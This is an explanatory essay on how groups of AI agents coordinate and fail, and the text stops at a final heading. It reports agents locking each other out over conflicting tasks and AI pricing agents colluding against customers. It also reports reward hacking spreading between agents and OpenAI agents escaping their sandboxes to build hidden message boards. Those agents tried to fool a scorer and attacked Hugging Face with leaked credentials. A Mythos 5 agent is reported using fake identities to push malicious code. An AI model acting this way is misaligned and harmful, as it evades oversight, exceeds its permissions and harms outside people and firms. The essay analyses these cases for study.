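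The 18 agents gave the same name without having agreed on it, which can look like coordination from outside. They had the same model and nearly the same prompt, so they gave the same answer, as the lone agents did with the letter A. This would have helped if they had needed a common name, but here it meant that they all started on the same job.

Acting alike also did harm when agents had to share something scarce. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents all decided to request a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Any one agent would have gained by asking often if the others had held back. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence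 in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, also studied agents that compete for limited resources, such as charging slots and bandwidth, and concluded that more intelligent agents can make the overall result worse.

### Sharing what only one agent knows

AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports a follow-up study in which De Marzo's team found that agents that behave well individually can unanimously make bad decisions. Anthropic tested a related weakness with *hidden-profile* tasks, which psychologists designed for human groups.

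Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same three points in A's favour, and each also knows one point in B's favour that the others don't. Each agent on its own sees more points for A, but together they know four for B. They will choose correctly only if they mention what they alone know and take seriously what the others add.

Anthropic ran 400 such decisions per model, on subjects such as hiring, investment and buying property. The four agents talked and then voted. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups running the other models. Deciding for the whole group by a single coin toss would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could reason well enough to choose correctly. The groups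 failed because agents either didn't bring up their own facts or gave way once the others seemed to agree. Human groups often fail in the same way.

Following the majority is useful for settling on an arbitrary letter, but in this task it leads a group to the wrong answer. Greater capability clearly helped, since Mythos 5 did much better than the other models. Its groups still got wrong about one in seven decisions that a single well-informed agent would have got right.

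Making agents more trusting would not solve this. An agent that believed everyone would be more open to the one colleague with a decisive fact, but it would also believe a liar. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent didn't know that any scout was unreliable, but it could have worked this out because the false reports eventually contradicted the true ones. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An agent has to judge which source to trust on which point, and people have reputations, courts and peer review to help them do this.

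### Settling a conflict

In the hidden-profile task, all four agents had the same goal. Anthropic also tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python server program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. The copies worked on separate machines, had full administrator rights on the machine where the program ran, and started with no information about each other. Anthropic did 120 runs per model and observed each run for four hours.

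All the models tested soon concluded that the others were sabotaging them and fought back. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing processes, and disguised their own code. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's script wouldn't stop it.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run was settled by *force* if one agent locked the others out, and by *passivity* if all but one gave up. A *truce* required all three to agree. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours.

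| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of runs unsettled |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours; in some runs an agent first won by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce |
| Mythos 5 | A truce in 98% of runs, some of them also after an agent had first won by force |

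In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict in a file and asked for a human to step in. Some apologised. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a background program it had disguised.

The newer models were clearly better at ending the conflict, but not more peaceful throughout. Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace, and these runs still count as truces. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner. In real use, an agent that locks out its colleagues for an hour could do serious damage even if it apologises afterwards.

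These percentages don't show how often agents fight in practice, because the researchers created the conflict on purpose and gave every agent the power to shut out the others. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. Anthropic writes that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment but gives no details. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, which may have made it easier for the agents to understand each other once they began to talk.

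A truce among the agents can also leave their users worse off. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to write the program in all three languages, measure which version ran fastest and keep the winner. The Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected to win, and in its private reasoning it reminded itself not to be seen "as metric shopping". When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents gave up their tasks. The contest settled the conflict, but nobody had asked the three users whether speed was their priority, and two of them did not get the program they had requested.

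## When does cooperation between agents harm other people?

Agents can cooperate well and still fail their users, as the Mythos 5 agents did with their speed contest. Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, as when the 18 agents all started on the same part of a game. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when three agents fought over the language of one program. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, such as in a market.

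Agents that cooperate better will miscoordinate less and have fewer conflicts, but they may collude more. Buyers get low prices largely because sellers cannot rely on each other to keep prices high. If sellers become good at settling on a shared price and responding to anyone who undercuts it, they profit at their customers' expense.

### When a high price can last

Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and every buyer goes to the cheapest. At some high price the sellers make a total profit of Π per round, and each gets Π/n. A seller that charges a penny less takes almost all of Π for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. This is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with more players, where undercutting is the way to defect. Keeping to the high price is at least as good as undercutting if

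(Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π

Dividing by Π and rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 2/3 (about 0.67) for 3 sellers and 7/8 (0.875) for 8. If total profit is 24 per round and δ is 0.8, each of 3 sellers earns 8 per round, which is worth 8/0.2 = 40 over time, so none of them gains by undercutting the others to take 24 now. Each of 8 sellers earns only 3 per round, worth 15 over time, so undercutting is better and the high price collapses.

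Fast pricing software makes the condition much easier to meet. If a seller values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today and prices change once a year, δ is 0.9, which meets the condition for up to 10 sellers. If prices change every hour, δ is about 0.99999, which meets it for more than 80,000, because a seller that undercuts the others gets only an hour of extra sales before they respond. With so many sellers, settling on a price without discussing it and noticing who has undercut it are harder than meeting the condition.

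### Learning algorithms in artificial markets

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple algorithms would find such prices by trial and error. It used Q-learners, which Bertrand and colleagues also studied in the prisoner's dilemma. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices. The algorithms could not communicate and started with no information about the market. The products differed a little, so undercutting did not win every customer. This lowered the threshold for two sellers from 0.5 to about 0.4, well below the algorithms' δ of 0.95.

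The study measures collusion by the profit gain

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ the profit if a single owner set all the prices. Δ is therefore 0 for competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. Two sellers reached 85%, three 64% and four 56%. In older laboratory experiments, people often colluded in pairs but almost never in groups of four or more, although some newer experiments found more collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes a faster-learning variant in which profits fell quickly as sellers joined but stayed slightly above the competitive level with ten.

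These Q-learners seem to have kept prices high by retaliating against price cuts, rather than because they had learned badly and were missing a chance to undercut. When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned gradually to the old level, as expected if the second cut was a punishment. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, below the threshold, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited choice of prices. Algorithms without memory, which cannot punish, also priced close to the competitive level.

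The main objection is that the pricing algorithms learned too slowly to matter. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, and firms could train their software in simulation first, but such training only partly carries over. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs.

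It's also unclear how closely Q-learners resemble the software that firms use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of these experiments rely on Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is widespread in pricing. The markets in the experiments are artificial too. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and that market was still far simpler than a real one.

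### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices in far fewer than 850,000 rounds, because they have already learned a great deal about business from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 rounds, equivalent to less than two weeks of hourly prices. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and its own notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or suggestion that the competitor was a computer. In 42 runs, the agents typically ended up charging well above competitive prices.

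The wording of the prompt made a large difference. One version encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Agents given the other version, which only repeated the importance of profit, came close to monopoly profits. The reminder that lower prices sell more gave GPT-4 no new information. In a later test, Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. This lowers δ in the formula above and should weaken collusion, but the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

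To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers went back to a point in a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. This is good evidence that trying to avoid a price war is one cause of the high prices, but it is probably not the main one, because only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Retaliation was also mild. In the runs with the highest prices, a 10-cent cut by one agent was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round.

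The behaviour persisted in a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had produced the higher prices. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 for a monopoly, which is a profit gain of 43% on Calvano's scale. The market still had only two sellers.

Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents that paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic counts as collusion.

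The agreements in the private channel are clear, but the price-matching is harder to interpret. Sellers with the same product and costs should also charge identical prices under perfect competition, where everyone sells at cost. Only the price level could distinguish collusion from competition, and Anthropic reports neither that level nor the number of runs. Agents also do not always cooperate when they can communicate. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same time.

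Cartels also formed in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which language-model agents run competing vending machines. Fish and colleagues cite the company's 2026 account as a case where models had ways to communicate other than through prices and used them to collude. They therefore expect that collusion could be worse in real markets than in their own experiment, where agents could not send messages. The simulation shows that current models can form a cartel in a longer and less abstract task. But it rewards profit and has no real customers or courts, and a few striking cases are not enough to estimate how often agents would collude for a real business.

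### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which provides the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and a public database records every price. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to competitors. They assumed a station had adopted the software if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

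According to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, adopting algorithmic pricing raised a petrol station's margin (its price minus its costs) by about 15%, for example from 8 to 9.2 cents a litre. Margins did not rise at stations with no nearby competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it, and then by almost 40%. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

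Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't, and their margins might have risen anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may encourage the software for reasons unrelated to local conditions. This works only if the brand did not change anything else that affects margins at the same time. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 version of the study, which estimated an increase of 9% in markets with competition and 28% in markets with two stations.

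Proving that collusion was the cause is harder still. Lone stations should also have gained if the software were just better at working out what each customer will pay. That leaves explanations that involve competitors, and not all of these are collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* presents a model in which prices rise because some firms can change them faster than others, without the punishments that usually sustain collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes algorithms that reach high prices even though they store too little history to threaten competitors. If neighbouring stations bought the same program, the software company could also have coordinated their prices, and outsiders cannot check this. The German data are convincing evidence that software can weaken competition, but weaker evidence that the algorithms learned to collude.

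### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also harm people by learning bad behavior from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments (with the design and predictions fixed in advance) on 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected for that one input.

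In most team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The rates below come from different experiments, all using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent had in view | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
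| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

Working in a team had little effect on the 33% cheating rate, although Vaid describes it as cheating that emerges spontaneously in teams. Single agents that read the sentence about acceptance cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Agents apparently took the sentence to mean that passing the tests was what counted, despite the explicit rule.

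The jump to 94% is more surprising. Agents probably take the accepted cheat as permission, and probably also learn from it how to pass a test that honest code always fails. The label matters, since the note about an audit cut copying from 96% to 68% in the same experiment. The method matters too, since most agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected. Having a teammate matters less. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's, but 72 of 84 still did so when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt, so peer pressure doesn't explain most of the effect.

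The habit of cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so little of the habit carried over.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. Some of these agents may not have been copying their neighbours, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the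 networks' second problem.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating only if they posted a warning in the team chat early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

These rates are not necessarily typical of all agents. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid mentions another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

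Vaid's agents did not need each other to cheat. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports more direct cooperation. The company Emergence AI ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats and found that agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions. This is a useful warning about what models can do, but eight simulations are too few to estimate how often they do it. Even behaviour that appeared in all eight could have a true rate of only about 63%. The company also designed the situations to test the models' limits, so such alliances might be much less common in ordinary work.

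### Harm without an agreement

Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices are generally lawful if autonomous algorithms reach them without communicating. Its example of an unlawful case involves poster sellers on Amazon who agreed on prices and then wrote software to carry out the agreement. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) describes newer lawsuits over rents, hotel rooms and health insurance payments, including one against the software company RealPage. The plaintiffs allege that competitors gave private data to a shared pricing service and accepted the prices it recommended. People and a common intermediary still play a central role in these cases.

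This law covers agents that write to each other about minimum prices fairly well. The messages are an agreement, and a court could hold a company responsible for its agent much as it can for an employee who fixes prices without permission. The law is harder to apply to Fish and colleagues' experiment, where the agents exchange no messages. They describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude, is told that it would not, and uses it in good faith. If the merchant's competitors do the same, customers may pay more even though nobody agreed to anything or wanted higher prices.

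Looking for the agents' intentions would not help much. Even if a language model has intentions, the plans it writes would not be enough to decide a legal case. A human shopkeeper may lawfully decide alone to avoid a price war, even though such a plan looks suspicious when prices are high.

A court could instead look at how the software behaves. Calvano and colleagues point out that investigators can test a pricing algorithm in a simulated market, which was never possible with a human manager. For example, investigators could lower a rival's price and see whether the algorithm retaliates. This test would catch the Q-learners, but not algorithms that reach high prices without threats. It would also be less reliable for language models, since changing one sentence in a prompt can change their prices.

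Judging by the price alone avoids these problems, but courts would need to know what the competitive price would have been, which is easy to calculate in a simulation and very hard for a real petrol station. A strict rule could also punish sellers that charge the same price because they have the same costs. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that antitrust law cannot solve the problem, because algorithms can harm consumers without any collusion. It proposes regulating when and how firms set prices. If sellers could change their prices only once a day, for example, a seller that undercut the others would keep the extra customers for a day instead of an hour.

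People can also be held responsible for harm they should have foreseen, even if they didn't intend it. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that firms caught breaking competition law might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed. Fish and colleagues quote an official of the US Department of Justice who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Holding people responsible for foreseeable harm seems the most workable approach, but it has a weakness that Hammond and colleagues call accountability diffusion. When many agents with different owners cause harm together, each owner can say that their own agent would have been harmless alone.

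The same approach works for Vaid's cheating agents, which had no agreement either. The people who run that system decide what it accepts, and Vaid recommends that they label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which doesn't require knowing what any agent intended. Removing the one sentence about acceptance reduced cheating with an empty record to 6%.

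## What happened when 1,200 isolated agents began to work together?

In Vaid's experiments, the researcher supplied the record that agents learned to cheat from. Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI built a shared record of their own, even though each was supposed to work alone. In July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

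Most public knowledge of the incident comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is an outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's *chain of thought*, the text a language model writes while reasoning. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to search it. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the second week of July. The account of what happened before and after depends on OpenAI's own statements.

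### From a missing file to a message board

OpenAI's agents worked in *sandboxes*, closed computer environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. But they all installed software from the same internal store, where they could also leave files. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note in the store to request a copy.

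The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. In late June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the store.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the board and getting disallowed access to the internet. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert traced it to agents using the store as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI then discovered the intrusion and replaced the store with a clean copy, which wiped the messages. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered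 the messages and shut the operation down. But according to OpenAI's later report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, with tens of thousands of agents. Some ran an internal research model that had trained while the first board was in use. By the next afternoon, agents were exchanging messages again, this time in folder names instead of files.

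The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent must exploit a particular security flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called the *flag*. In some tasks, the flaw can't give access to the flag, which the designers had not intended. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, concluded after many hours that its task was one of these. It had noticed traces of other agents in the store, and late on 8 July it posted a request for ideas. It didn't know that agents had started a smaller board elsewhere in the store a few hours earlier. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board that its request started, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

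Two separate boards in one day suggest that the idea came easily to these models and did not depend on one agent's luck.

### A coordinator that nobody appointed

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it, and another agent later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Although OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, most of what the agents did over the next four days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past the check they expected.

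About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger *budget*, the amount of computing it could use before its run ended. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. The new agent then gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents worked on swapping the program they had to attack for an easier one, while others tried to alter the records of their actions or interfere with the scoring. Many passed parts of their assignments on to others.

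The result was looser than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. While the successor was active, it sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Many others joined whatever project was under way. Even so, this coordinator seems to have had more effect than the CEO that Anthropic appointed in its game-building swarms, although nobody had told the other agents to obey it.

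The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could be the "owner" of a shared resource, ask others to "HOLD", or "VETO" a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar case and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

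At other times the rules were little more than a formality. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another asked for a hold, found that someone had overwritten its work anyway, and suspected a reckless or malicious colleague. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Some agents set off their own monitoring programs, raising false alarms, then apologised to the board.

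Useful ideas did not always spread. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, but no one wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who had written each message. Nineteen agents sent 429 signed messages that day, although at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

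Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with much more time. But by 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer they imagined, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk its own result. For example, the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped working. An agent could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board at that point, but it would be too late for that agent to use it, and a mistake could make the agent fail. The coordinator told some agents to recruit volunteers that had little budget left.

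One volunteer tried to force its environment to restart and never reported back. Its transcript ends just after the attempt, and the other agents warned everyone not to try the same thing. Another agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and added "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that "continuity and fairness says go".

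Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, which partly explains this behaviour. An agent that had seen its flag too early called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find this in its transcript and fail it. The threat of retaliation, which can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, doesn't explain the behaviour, because nobody can reward or punish an agent whose run has ended.

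Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent estimates it has a 2% chance of passing. If it sacrifices its run, there is a 50% chance that 300 other agents will each become one percentage point more likely to pass. The agent gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the others gain 0.5 × 300 × 0.01 = 1.5. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse. But it should agree if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/75 of its own, so even a slight tendency to help is enough.

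The agents' reasoning shows such a tendency. They often wrote about helping their "peers" or "the collective", shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and rarely seemed to leave the work to others. One volunteer gave in to pressure with a very large budget left, but it too thought it was poisoned. The tendency had limits. The agent that first suggested gathering information from the scorer prepared an experiment in its own run, then removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

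### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and asked the board for login details. The next day, agent 38148c found 14 working credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal data. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join the attack. Among 533 agents already established on the board, the share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

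By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private collections of source code.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

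| Reason in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

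The AI classifier judged that about 60 of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and only about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records, although OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to steal solutions. This makes sense, because the agents already had a way to work out their flags. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail, and found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Still, nearly every agent mentioned something it could use itself, and only a fifth mentioned helping others. The attack needed much less altruism than the experiments in which agents risked their own runs.

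Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. Agent 38148c, which had found the credentials and the first way in, vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the email was never sent.

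Agents asked each other, not people, for permission. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent alerted one.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, while investigating an alert about an intrusion into its own systems. In that second intrusion, agents running a different internal model had regained administrator access to the software store using material that earlier agents had left there. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* notes that very little is public about the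 second intrusion, which the outside investigation did not cover.

### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI proposes several causes, some with much stronger evidence than others. The best supported is reward hacking. OpenAI searched its training records and found that it had rewarded agents for similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to copy the original and received the reward. Another had to publish a social media post with a particular time stamp, which the site did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of probing became more common during training, as one would expect from reinforcement learning.

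Strong evidence also suggests that impossible tasks played a part. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI attributes this to persistence, since its models rarely gave up, and they tried more forbidden methods as time went on. But an agent that works for longer also has more time to find the board by chance, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

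However, having an impossible task was not enough by itself to make an agent use the board. If the tasks were spread evenly over at least 20,000 agents, more than 4,000 agents had a task that no model had ever solved. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so most of those 4,000 never used it.

OpenAI also blames habits from multi-agent training. It trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it trained the research model in particular to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its records show that agents in training occasionally improvised their own communication channels when the tool was switched off, and that training reinforced this. Unauthorised communication did not become more frequent during the run OpenAI studied, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. These records are good evidence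 that the habit existed before July.

The origin of the habit is less clear. OpenAI believes that the models learned from the official tool that working with others helps, and applied that lesson where they had no such tool. This is plausible but conjecture. The research model was also in training while the first message board was available, so it could have learned directly that leaving notes in the store led to reward. OpenAI could test these explanations by training similar models with only the tool or only the board, but its report describes no such experiment.

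The evidence is weakest for the claim that agents adopted goals from each other. OpenAI says that messages from peers caused models to depart from their goals, and some of the agents' reasoning supports this. One admitted that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The sudden rise in participation on 11 July also looks like peer influence, but 38148c had just found a way in, and an agent that wanted information about the scorer had reason to use it whether or not others did.

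Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so their peers may only have helped them justify what they were already inclined to do. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied an accepted cheat even when it appeared to be their own earlier work, so the copying may not have depended on peers. Agents on the board clearly took methods and assignments from each other, but it is uncertain whether they also took on new goals, because nearly all of them were trying to pass the same test from the start.

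### Mythos 5 and the fake accounts

A smaller incident later that July involved a model from another company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes it in its *Incident Report*. Across 122 runs, AISI had seven models try to solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. It gave them internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

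In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single long effort by one agent, so the total overstates the number of separate decisions.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

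The cooperation was much simpler than at OpenAI. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. This resembles the notes of May more than the organised groups of July. But it shows that agents from another developer can also start to cooperate through whatever they all have access to. Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains its models to work together much as OpenAI does, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

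The AISI case also suggests that impossible tasks are not the only cause. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed the task's limits to succeed. In others, the agent had all the instructions it needed for the intended solution and still exceeded the limits. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told.

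One possible excuse is that the agent thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the evaluation in a safe setting. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies. A model's belief that it is in a test is therefore a weak reason to dismiss its behaviour in that test.

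### A warning or an outlier?

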